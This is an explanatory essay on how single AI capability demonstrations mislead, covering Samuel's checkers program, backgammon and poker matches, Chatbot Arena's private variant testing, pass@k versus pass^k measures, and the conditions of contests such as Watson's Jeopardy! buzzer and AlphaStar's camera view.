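# Why one-off demonstrations of AI capability mislead, and how evaluation design can prevent it

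## What a capability demonstration can and cannot establish

A capability demonstration is a public showing that an artificial intelligence (AI) system did something on a particular occasion. It may be a match against a human champion, a video of a robot at work, or a company's announcement that its model has solved a hard problem. Many demonstrations are one-offs, meaning that someone runs the test once or a few times with no plan for anyone to repeat it. People often infer a general and dependable ability from the single performance, and sometimes they are right. A public failure can also mislead, by persuading people that machines cannot do something they will soon do well. An early and unusually well-documented case comes from checkers.

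### Samuel's program and Robert Nealey

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program running by 1952 and a version that learned from experience by 1955. On each turn, the program looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and picked the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent would also play well. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the balance of pieces, and much of the learning was adjusting the weights. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a program could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play a better game than the person who wrote it. He liked studying games partly because play against people offered "a convincing demonstration for those who do not believe that machines can learn".

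IBM also saw the value of a demonstration. Samuel's checkers program appeared on television in February 1956. According to Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who later built a much stronger checkers program, IBM's president, Thomas Watson, predicted that showing the program to shareholders would raise the share price by fifteen points, and it did. Schaeffer's account of Samuel's work, from *One Jump Ahead* (1997), also appears in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*.

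In 1961 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who were editing the first anthology of AI research, asked Arthur Samuel for a paper with an appendix giving his checkers program's best game. Samuel took this as a reason to challenge a strong player. He chose Robert Nealey, a blind player, and the program beat him in 1962.

IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". Schaeffer found that his tournament results supported neither claim. Nealey won the Connecticut title in 1966, four years after the game, and no recognised master had ever won that event. He did not enter the U.S. championship or the other leading tournaments. He called himself a master, and his reputation seems to have come from beating local players.

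Schaeffer analyzed the game with Chinook, the checkers program he and his colleagues began in 1989. By Chinook's analysis, the game was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move. According to Nealey, almost all the earlier moves had already been published, except where he left the published lines to try to upset the computer's timing. On move 16, he moved the last man off his own back row. A man that reaches the opponent's back row becomes a king, which can also move backwards, so Nealey had given his computer opponent a king for nothing. Only one other move would have held the draw. The 1995 version of Chinook had to search only eleven ply ahead (one ply is one player's move) to find that Nealey's position was lost.

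Nine moves later, the program gave up its advantage with its twenty-fifth move. Samuel's notes on the game praise the move as a master stroke. Schaeffer identified it as a terrible blunder that weakened the program's back row and allowed Nealey to get a king and draw, and he thought he was the first to point this out in print. Nealey missed the chance and conceded two moves later. He wrote afterwards that the machine had played a perfect ending. The result therefore depended on three errors, two by Nealey and one by the program, and neither Nealey nor Samuel noticed the program's error.

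Nealey played the program again the following year, in six simultaneous games by mail that lasted more than five months. He typed his moves on postcards and sent them to IBM's research center, where the program took about a minute a move on average and up to five minutes on hard positions. Nealey won one game and drew the other five. Counting the earlier game, he and the program had each won one game and drawn five.

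Stronger players did better than Nealey. According to Schaeffer, IBM sponsored the 1966 world championship match between Walter Hellman, the American title-holder, and Derek Oldbury of England, on condition that both men also played the program. Each played it four times, and it lost all eight games "rather easily". Samuel gave a different account in a footnote to *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967). He dated the program's match with Hellman to 1965, did not mention Oldbury, and wrote that Hellman won all four games played by mail but only drew a fifth, played hurriedly across the board.

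Samuel is probably right about the date. The University of Alberta's *Walter Hellman* lists a title match in 1965, in which Hellman beat Oldbury, and none in 1966. The scores are harder to reconcile. Schaeffer may have counted the four mail games and missed the draw, or he and Samuel may have had different games in mind. The program won no games in either account. Samuel added that K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, had recently beaten current versions of it on two occasions.

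### The belief that checkers was solved

These losses did little to correct the impression left by the win. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman predicted that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years. In 1979 Thomas Hoover wrote in *Omni* magazine that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years earlier, and Richard Restak, in a book on the brain from the same year, wrote that an improved version of Samuel's program was "virtually unbeatable". Schaeffer collected these remarks as the legacy of the Nealey game. This slightly overstates the connection, since Bellman was only making a forecast and Hoover's sentence does not mention Samuel.

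Specialists also misremembered the game. McCarthy and Feigenbaum's (1990) obituary, *Arthur Samuel*, called Nealey the reigning state champion and the fourth-ranked player in the nation, although Feigenbaum had co-edited the anthology for which Samuel arranged the game. The IEEE Computer Society's biography, *Arthur Lee Samuel*, which is still online, gives the same ranking and states that the program "played championship level checkers". IBM has become more careful, and its *The games that helped AI evolve* describes Nealey as a self-described master and the program's later record against people as "mixed".

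Samuel did not share the belief, and his papers described the program's limits. The abstract of his 1967 paper describes it as "still unable to outplay checker masters". Ten years later the program played two games by telephone against a newer program from Duke University, and the Duke program seemed to have winning chances in both when time ran out. In *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, Samuel (1977) wrote that the contest was less definitive than one might have liked, that a rematch seemed in order, and that neither program had yet beaten the very best human players.

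Researchers meanwhile turned to chess and largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years, according to the University of Alberta. In 1992 Schaeffer asked an official at NSERC, Canada's main agency for funding scientific research, why it had rejected his 1991 application to study AI through checkers. The official's first response was, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" This is a disappointed applicant's memory of the conversation, and the agency may have had other reasons.

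Nobody had solved checkers in 1992. To solve a game is to determine its result when neither player makes a mistake, which is a much stronger achievement than beating people at it. Chinook lost narrowly to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, that year, and by 1996 it was much stronger than any human player. Even then its developers did not know the result of perfect play. According to the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*, their first attempt to find it failed and they put the project on hold. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play leads to a draw, so Hoover's sentence, which was false when he wrote it, was close to true seventeen years later. The game has roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The team worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of perfect play from all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer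 pieces, then searched forwards from the opening until the relevant lines of play reached positions in that database. The proof includes a strategy that never loses from the starting position.

### Four claims that one game may seem to support

People who hear of a win like the one over Nealey can take it as support for several different claims:

1. An existence claim is the claim that a system can do something at least once under some conditions.
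2. A reliability claim is the claim that a system succeeds at a stated rate on a stated kind of task.
3. A superiority claim is the claim that a system is better than a stated human or machine opponent.
4. A robustness claim is the claim that performance holds when opponents or conditions change, including opponents who look for weaknesses.

The 1962 game showed that a computer program could win a complete game of checkers against a capable adult. One success is enough to establish an existence claim like this, and since Samuel published the moves, anyone can check how well the program played. The wording of the claim matters, though, because Nealey was not a master and the game did not show that a program could beat one. The hurried draw with Hellman is arguably more impressive, since it showed that the program could draw a single game against a world champion.

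One game gives almost no information about reliability. Samuel's evidence for it came from a different test, in which he ran the program through positions from published games and compared its preferences with the moves the book recommended. On 895 test positions, after the program had studied about 174,000 book moves, it rated the book move above every alternative 38 percent of the time. In another 26 percent of cases, it rated exactly one other move as high or higher. Because two moves are often equally good, Samuel took the sum, 64 percent, as a reasonable estimate of how often the program would choose an acceptable move without looking ahead. Agreeing with a book is not the same as winning games, but this rate, measured on a defined task, is better evidence of the program's ordinary play than the Nealey game.

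One win also could not show that the program was better than Nealey, since evenly matched players beat each other too. The program and Nealey drew five of their seven games. If two equal players drew at that rate, each would win about one game in seven. A program no stronger than Nealey would therefore have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of winning the first game, though seven games are too few to establish the draw rate. The rematch, if anything, favoured Nealey. The broader claim that computers now played checkers better than people had no support in 1962, and Hellman's results contradicted it soon afterwards. Samuel's 1959 paper claimed superiority only over the person who wrote the program, Samuel himself, who said in 1967 that he was "not a very good checker player".

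The evidence mostly suggests that the program was not robust. It coped when Nealey left the published lines to try to unsettle it. But Samuel observed that the masters who had beaten it had all asked searching questions about how it worked, while good players who failed to win were usually in awe of it and didn't try to understand it. An anonymous reviewer of his paper suggested that Hellman did better by mail because he had time to form deep plans, which the program could not do. These impressions come from a small number of players, but they fit the game results and suggest that the program's success depended a good deal on what its opponent knew and how long that opponent had to think.

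### Testing a result again

Reproduction means getting the same result from the same materials, while replication means getting a consistent result from a new test. If someone had loaded the 1962 version of Samuel's program, entered Nealey's moves and got the same replies, that would have been a reproduction. It would have confirmed that the machine chose those moves, but given no further evidence of how strong a player it was. The six games by mail were an attempt at replication, and the program's win did not replicate.

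The value of a reproduction depends on the claim. The 2007 solution of checkers is a mathematical result, so re-running the computation and getting the same answer largely confirms it. Schaeffer and colleagues put the proof online, and others have independently verified some of the computations. For a claim about how well a program plays, an exact re-run leaves the main questions open, and the program needs to be tested against new opponents. Both checks require someone to keep the materials and describe the test properly, which reporting standards now try to ensure.

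### From a performance to a belief about ability

Several steps led from Nealey's defeat to the official's remark thirty years later, and a demonstration can mislead at each one. The demonstration consisted of one game. The editors had asked for the program's best game and were unlikely to print a loss in that appendix, so readers of the anthology could not judge the program's average play from that game. It also mattered that Samuel chose the opponent and that his employer described that opponent to the public. Hellman's results suggest that the pace of play mattered too.

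Samuel kept his program in working order, so other researchers could still test it years later. In 1977 he could reload a version from 1970 and let the Duke team play against it. The program was also tested again after the Nealey game, and within five years of that game Samuel had reported its losses to Hellman and Hanson in IBM's own research journal. Restak and Hoover were writing more than a decade after those losses appeared in print, and the NSERC official was speaking a quarter of a century after them, yet all three seem to have taken in the win but not the later losses. Researchers have since run experiments on this kind of generalisation from a single performance.

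## How little a few trials, or the best of many, can show

Samuel's program won its first game against Nealey and none of the next six. Anyone who judged the program by the first game had a sample of one, and we can calculate exactly how little one game shows.

### What a few results can rule out

A system with a true success rate of 5 percent will succeed on a single trial one time in twenty. Statisticians conventionally reject an assumption that makes the observed result less likely than that, so one success in one trial rules out only success rates below 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. (The calculation is one-sided, meaning that it tests only how low the rate could be.) A system that fails nine times in ten could still have produced this result. Likewise, a single public failure rules out only success rates above 95 percent.

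Further successes raise the lower limit slowly. After n successes in n trials, the lowest rate still compatible with the results is the nth root of 0.05, which is 37 percent for three trials and 74 percent for ten. It takes 59 successes without a failure to support the claim that a system works at least 95 percent of the time. These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the uses people have in mind.

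Match scores have much the same problem. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ over six games, winning two, losing one and drawing three. With a win worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, Deep Blue averaged 0.583 points a game, or 58 percent. The six results have a standard deviation of 0.34. Dividing that by the square root of six gives a standard error of 0.14, which measures how much luck would move the average from one such match to another. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the results, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from about 31 to 86 percent.

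Chess players usually express such differences in Elo ratings, which measure playing strength so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score. A player who can expect a share s of the points is 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) rating points stronger than the opponent. On this scale the interval runs from about −140 to +310, so the winner of such a match could be clearly weaker than the opponent or far stronger. Even this interval is too narrow. The calculation assumes that match averages follow a normal distribution, which is only roughly true for six games, and a standard correction for small samples widens the interval to about 19 to 98 percent of the points.

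The odds can also be calculated without approximation. Suppose two equal players draw half their games and each win a quarter. Each game is then equivalent to two tosses of a fair coin, with half a point for each head. A six-game match is twelve tosses, and a given player wins it with at least seven heads, which happens 39 percent of the time.

Detecting a modest advantage takes more games than any champion will agree to play. Suppose there are no draws and one player wins 55 percent of games in the long run, an advantage of about 35 Elo points. An 80 percent chance of distinguishing this player from an equal, at the usual 5 percent significance level, requires about 780 games. For a player who wins 60 percent, about 200 are enough. Draws reduce the number of games needed because they make the results less variable. If half the games are draws, about 390 are enough for a player who scores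 55 percent.

### The backgammon program that beat a world champion

Dice and cards add another source of luck. On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, a program called BKG 9.8 played an exhibition match against Luigi Villa, who had just become world backgammon champion. They played to seven points for a winner-take-all purse of $5,000, and the program won 7–1. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and former world correspondence chess champion, wrote the program. In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, Berliner (1980) called the win the first by a man-made entity over a world champion at a recognised intellectual activity, and the most important result so far in contests between machines and people.

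In the same paper, Berliner explained why the result was weak evidence of the program's strength. The program won four of the match's five games, and reached seven points because backgammon players can offer to double the stakes. After reviewing the moves, Berliner concluded that Villa was "certainly the better player". Villa made no serious errors in moving his men, though watching experts thought he was wrong to concede the second game when the program offered to double. The program made at least eight plays ranging from doubtful to obviously bad. It also accepted a double in the third game that the experts thought it should have declined, but luck at the end of that game saved it.

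Berliner also had the program choose a move in each of Villa's positions. It matched 51 of Villa's 80 unforced moves. Of the 29 differences, Berliner judged the program's choice clearly better in one and clearly worse in seven, and thought the other 21 needed stronger players to judge. This comparison covers 80 decisions and depends much less on lucky dice than the score does, so it is better evidence of relative skill than the match result.

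*Computer Beats Backgammon Champ* (Bishop, 1979) reports that Berliner, an intermediate player, still considered himself "just a little bit better" than his program, even though it had beaten the world champion badly. Berliner said that the dice had favoured the program, and that anyone who beats a champion like that must have had luck.

Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would have about a one-in-three chance of beating a world-class player in a match to seven points, and a considerably smaller chance in a match to 25. Local bookmakers had offered odds of 3 to 2 on the program and 1 to 2 on Villa, which implies a little under a 40 percent chance of the program winning after removing the bookmakers' margin.

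We can use these numbers to calculate how much the win should have changed anyone's mind. The two hypotheses are that the program was Villa's equal and would win such a match half the time, and that it was a good intermediate player and would win a third of the time. By Bayes' rule, a win multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by ½ divided by ⅓, or 1.5. Someone who had given world-class play a 10 percent chance before the match, or odds of 1 to 9, should have moved to odds of 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent. A loss should have lowered that estimate to about 8 percent. It would take six such wins in a row to raise it above 50 percent.

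The calculation uses only the fact that the program won. The 7–1 margin perhaps adds a little evidence, though doubling makes margins erratic, and the quality of the play adds much more. According to Berliner, spectators came to laugh and instead saw steady play, with some correct moves that even the experts had not anticipated. An earlier version had also scored 78 percent of the points in 100 games against the best commercial backgammon machine, and journalists who played the program in the week before the match lost about 80 percent of the time. There was good evidence that BKG 9.8 was a strong program, but very little evidence that it was of championship class. Berliner wrote that a longer series, or several short ones, would have been much more useful.

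### Removing luck from poker

Poker researchers had the same difficulty on a larger scale. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two hidden cards and may bet any amount up to all their chips, so a few large pots can outweigh thousands of ordinary hands. Players measure results in units of the big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) had a program play a million hands against itself, and its results had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand. With that much noise, the 95 percent confidence interval after 80,000 hands still extends about 9 big blinds per 100 hands in either direction, which professionals consider a huge winning margin.

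One remedy is to deal the same cards twice. In duplicate play, two people play against the program in separate rooms, and each holds the cards that the program holds against the other. In an example from Ganzfried (2015), *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, one person has a pair of aces against the program's pair of kings and wins $5,000, while in the other room the program has the aces and wins $10,000. The first result alone suggests that the human played better, but the program won more with the same cards, which suggests that the program played better.

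Duplicate play reduces luck without removing it, partly because good poker players have to choose some actions at random to avoid being predictable. It also can't make a very short match reliable. In 2007 the University of Alberta's program Polaris played four duplicate matches of 500 hands against professionals, in a simpler form of the game with fixed bet sizes. It won one, tied one and lost two. An improved version in 2008 won three, lost two and tied one, which Ganzfried counts as a victory for the machine. But a program exactly as good as its opponents would win at least three of five untied matches half the time.

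Another remedy is to estimate how lucky each hand was and correct for it. Burch and colleagues developed a method called AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), which does this in two ways:

- It examines each point in the hand at which chance, or the program's own randomised strategy, selected one of several possibilities. It compares the estimated value of what happened with the average value of everything that could have happened. If the card that came was worth three chips more to the program than the average card, AIVAT takes three chips off the program's result.
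- It uses the fact that the opponent cannot see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. AIVAT therefore replaces the single result with an average over all the hands the program might have held, weighted by how likely each one was given the program's betting.

Burch and colleagues proved that the corrections average to zero even when the value estimates are poor, so the method favours neither side and no player can look better by adapting to it. With poor estimates, it just removes less of the luck. In their tests it reduced the standard deviation by 68 percent, compared with 39 percent for a combination of earlier methods. Because the number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, a 68 percent reduction gives the same certainty from about a tenth of the hands.

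Anyone applying AIVAT must know the program's strategy, including the probabilities of actions it did not take, so outsiders usually need the developers' help. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), researchers have used such methods to evaluate the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus, and in several editions of the annual competition for poker programs.

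### Claudico and Libratus

The most obvious remedy is to play more hands. Carnegie Mellon did so in two matches against professionals, with different results.

Its program Claudico played four of the world's best specialists in April and May 2015. Each specialist played 20,000 hands, 80,000 in total, with duplicate scoring. The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Ganzfried, who had helped build Claudico, called this a relatively decisive win for the humans. The margin was statistically significant at the 90 percent level but not at 95 percent.

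The university instead called the same result a "statistical tie" (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*). Tuomas Sandholm, the professor who directed the project, said in a statement quoted by Card Player that even a statistical tie with such players was "a tremendous achievement".

This is a misleading use of statistics. When a result falls short of significance, the data have failed to rule out equality, which is different from showing it. The 95 percent interval was centred on 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands and only just included zero, so it must have extended to at least 18. The match was therefore about as compatible with a tie as with a human advantage twice the size of the one observed.

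Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon's Poker-Playing AI Loses Tournament* (2015) gives individual totals that suggest how much luck remained. Bjorn Li won 529,033 chips, Doug Polk won 213,671 and Dong Kim won 70,491, while Jason Les lost 80,482. Li and Kim were partners in the duplicate scoring, as were Polk and Les, so it is fairer to compare the pairs. Li and Kim won 599,524 chips between them, and Polk and Les won 133,189, although several players had ranked Polk first in the world. Some of this difference may be skill, but across 40,000 hands per pair, much of it could easily be luck.

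In January 2017 Carnegie Mellon tried again with a new program, Libratus, and a match that was 50 percent longer. Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals, including Les and Kim. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, it won by 1,766,250 chips. That is 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and Libratus finished ahead of each player individually. Brown and Sandholm (2017) reported a p-value of 0.0002, which means that equal players would produce a margin this large about once in 5,000 matches.

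Most of the extra certainty came from the larger margin. If the humans had kept up their margin of 9.16 big blinds against Claudico for 120,000 hands, with the same amount of luck per hand, their result would barely have passed the 95 percent threshold.

The p-value also assumes that the hands were independent and alike, which was not quite true. The professionals adapted during the match, and so did Libratus, which spent each night computing responses to bet sizes its opponents had been using. Brown and Sandholm acknowledged this and offered the figure as a guide to how much luck was involved. The exact p-value is therefore unreliable, but such a margin over so many hands leaves little doubt that Libratus was better than these four players. The result also supports a modest claim of robustness, since the players had 20 days to look for weaknesses.

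Programs can play each other for much longer than people can, so researchers can test the parts of a system separately. Brown and Sandholm played Libratus against their earlier program, which had won the 2016 competition for poker programs. With only its precomputed strategy, Libratus lost by 0.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 1.5, so that test did not show which program was better. The full system, which also worked out new strategies during play, won by 6.3, with a margin of error of 2.8.

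### The best of many tries

In all of these matches the public knew how many games or hands the two sides played. A different problem arises when someone makes many attempts and shows only the best one. A system that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A viewer who sees only the success will probably take it for one success in one trial and conclude that the success rate is unlikely to be below 5 percent. Even that weak conclusion does not follow if there may have been any number of hidden failures.

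Reporting only the best score also inflates the result. Suppose a developer tests several equally good versions of a system, and each score is the true value plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score will exceed the true value by 0.56σ for two versions, 1.54σ for ten, 1.87σ for twenty and 2.25σ for fifty. On a test of 100 questions, a system with a 50 percent chance of answering each one correctly has a σ of 5 percentage points, so the best of twenty runs will average about 59 percent.

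If the versions differ in true quality, picking the highest score is also a sensible way to find a good one. If that quality varies with a standard deviation of τ, the winner's lead over the average version will be partly real and partly luck, in the ratio of τ² to σ². If the developer tests the winner again, on average only the real part of the lead will remain.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

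People have disputed how much of such a lead on Chatbot Arena is luck. On this website, users type a request, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores on a scale like Elo's, and its leaderboard has greatly influenced the press and the AI industry.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the version they preferred. Their data covered about two million of these paired comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025, along with the models' responses about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models,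 and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found 10 variants from Google and none from academic laboratories.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They used Cohere's models to measure the advantage directly. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

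The 17-point gap between the identical copies must be luck, and a gap that size is unsurprising because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so users probably did like some versions of the larger model somewhat more than others.

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company gains by testing many variants. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. These figures cannot both be right, since more variants should produce a larger gain.

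LMArena, which operates the site, disputed the 100-point figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen how much the simulated scores varied, and that this choice determined the answer. In LMArena's own analysis, the gain from 50 variants was about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and it shrank as users continued to vote. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation did not separate real differences between variants from luck, and that helping developers choose their best model is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena also denied that the practice was secret or reserved for favoured companies. It had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

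LMArena is probably closer to the truth about how much luck can add to a score. The formula above gives its figure of 11 points for fifty variants if each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The standard errors in Cohere's experiment were roughly twice as large, so the gain there would be 20 to 25 points. That is enough to pass several competitors, but far less than 100 points.

The rest of the gain comes from real differences between variants, and here the critics have the better argument. Readers of the leaderboard can't tell whether a company tested one variant or 27. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply didn't address this. He argued that leaving out the other scores without saying so hides useful information about how good a company is at building models. The winning variant may also just be the one that best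 suits the site's users. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with increasing amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by people.

Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena promised a weaker measure. If a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until users had cast 2,000 new votes. New votes reduce the effect of luck on the score, but readers still would not know how many variants the provider had tried.

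### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers test language models with two measures that make the number of tries explicit. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance of success in all k. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but has a 43 percent chance of succeeding all eight times.

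The right measure depends on the use. If a computer can check every answer, as it can with a formal mathematical proof, a user can discard the failures, so pass@k is the relevant number. If the model acts on its answers without a check, for example by sending payments, pass^k matters more.

The average on a single try cannot replace either measure. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of questions correctly. The first has a 90 percent chance on every question, while the second always answers the same 90 percent correctly and always fails the rest. Only repeated tries on the same questions can tell them apart. Over eight tries, the first has a pass^8 of 43 percent and the second has a pass^8 of 90 percent.

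*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to current models, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 percent on a stricter measure, family pass^4, which requires consistent success across repeated tries and related questions. A drop of roughly this size is expected, because four independent answers, each with a 96 to 98 percent chance of being right, will all be right 85 to 92 percent of the time.

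Kelly and colleagues also compared a wider group of twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including smaller and faster ones. Every model scored between 98.5 and 100 percent on family pass@4, which requires only one success, but scores on family pass^4 ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent. A demonstration that needed only one success would have made the least reliable of these models look about as good as the most reliable.

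The questions were also selected, this time in favour of failure. Kelly and colleagues took their categories from AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions. They kept a question as the starting point for a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would seem absurd. Each question therefore had 20 chances to draw a wrong answer. If every model had only a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong on each try, the question would still meet the first condition 64 percent of the time. The models' scores on the finished test therefore probably understate how reliably they answer easy questions in general.

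Mistakes shared on social media are selected in a similar way, but with no record of the number of tries. A screenshot of a chatbot failing at simple arithmetic may show the only attempt or one of thousands by different users. If it is genuine, it shows that the model can fail, but not how often.

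## How the conditions of a demonstration shape its result

Even a complete record of a system's successes and failures leaves out the conditions it worked under, such as the rules, the time limit, the information it received and the software around it. The pace of play, for instance, seems to have affected the results of Hellman's games against Samuel's checkers program. A result therefore shows only how a system performed under particular conditions, and the party that hopes for a good result often sets them. IBM both built Deep Blue and staged its 1997 match with Kasparov.

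### Fairness between people and machines

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, reviewed well-known contests between people and machines in backgammon, chess, Go and video games. They listed seven dimensions of fairness:

- Input: do both sides receive the same information in the same form? A person sees part of a video game's map on a screen, while a program may receive a list of objects and their exact positions.
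- Output: can both sides take the same actions, with the same speed and precision?
- Experience: have they practised for the same amount of time, under the same conditions?
- Knowledge: can both use the same material compiled by others, such as tables of chess openings?
- Compute: do they have the same computing power, however one measures it?
- Psychology: do fear, stress and fatigue affect both?
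- Common sense: do both know ordinary facts that help in the game, such as that dragons are dangerous and coins are worth collecting? This one usually favours people.

Canaan and colleagues consider a contest unfair when circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Weight lifting is fair even though the strongest lifter wins, but chess would be unfair if physically stronger players started with better pieces. They concluded that a completely fair contest between a human and a machine would require the machine to be essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human's history of experience.

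They reached this conclusion partly by considering how organisers might equalise the two sides. Deep Blue tried out moves internally, but tournament rules forbid a human player to do the same on a spare board. Organisers could allow the human a spare board, then reference tables, then a chess program, until the same algorithm was choosing both players' moves. Organisers could instead ban the machine from using techniques that seem unfair to the human, but critics can describe any technique as mere calculation, so eventually no machine's win would count.

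The conclusion follows if fairness means equality in all seven dimensions, but nobody applies that standard to contests between people. As Canaan and colleagues point out, human sports regulate input and output, for instance with weight classes and drug bans, and mostly treat differences in knowledge, calculation and nerve as part of a player's skill. The researchers' own definition of fairness also requires less than full equality. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, needed a person to place its stones, but a robot arm would not have made it a better player or the match fairer.

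A match can therefore be fair enough to test a superiority claim, provided that someone first says which differences count as skill. Canaan and colleagues argue more convincingly against their main target, the inference from winning a game to having human-level intelligence, because almost any difference between a person and a machine could matter to that inference. They did not think the wins were worthless, and noted that researchers often follow a milestone by removing some of the machine's advantages. Changing a condition and seeing what happens to the result is usually more informative than arguing about whether the original contest was fair.

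### Watson's buzzer

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants ever on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Over two games Watson won $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600.

On *Jeopardy!* the host reads a clue aloud, then a staff member activates the buzzers and a light comes on. The first contestant to press answers, and anyone who presses too early is locked out for a quarter of a second. Watson received the clue as text and an electronic signal when the buzzers became active, and it could press within about eight milliseconds. People take roughly a fifth of a second to react to a light, so good players anticipate the end of the host's sentence instead. Because Watson only reacted to the signal, a person with perfect timing could still beat it, as IBM pointed out, but only by pressing in the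 few milliseconds after the buzzers became active and before Watson pressed.

The show's staff had tried to reduce this advantage. Watson originally buzzed in electronically, so they asked that it press a physical button like the other contestants. IBM built a device to do this, but Watson was still faster.

When all three contestants know an answer, the first to buzz gets the money. Jennings wrote in *Slate* after the match that in games between people, the fastest thumb wins more often than the fastest brain. The final scores therefore probably exaggerate how much better Watson was at answering questions. Watson had also won 71 percent of 55 practice games against former champions. Those extra games reduce the effect of luck, but they don't remove the advantage of Watson's buzzer speed, which it had in every game.

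A random delay on Watson's button would have separated speed from knowledge, but the producers did not add one. IBM's engineers did use a measure that excluded buzzer speed, which was how often Watson was right on the clues it was confident enough to attempt. By the end of 2010, its accuracy was in the same range as that of winning human contestants. This is good evidence that Watson could compete with champions at answering this kind of clue, but not that it was three times as good as Jennings. It is not evidence of how well Watson would perform in other uses, such as medicine, where IBM later tried to sell it.

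### AlphaStar's camera and its clicks

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and can see only the areas near their own units. In private matches in December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind showed these games in January 2019 and followed them with a live game, which Komincz won.

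Between the private matches and the live game, DeepMind changed what the program could see. According to Canaan and colleagues, the earlier version could observe every visible part of the map at once, while the live version had to move a camera as a person does.

AlphaStar's wider view may not have been the only reason it won the earlier games. The live match was only one game, and other things had changed too. The live version had trained for seven days instead of fourteen, and Komincz had already played AlphaStar five times. DeepMind had also used a different version of the program in every private game, so neither professional could learn one opponent's habits. In the live game, Komincz found that AlphaStar kept pulling its army home to deal with a small raiding party, and he exploited this repeatedly. DeepMind reported that in its internal tests the camera version was almost as strong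 as the others.

AlphaStar's speed was also in dispute. DeepMind reported that it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than Komincz's 390. The averages were misleading because people make many redundant clicks, while AlphaStar's actions were precise. In battle, it could exceed 1,000 actions a minute and control many units at once in ways no person could match.

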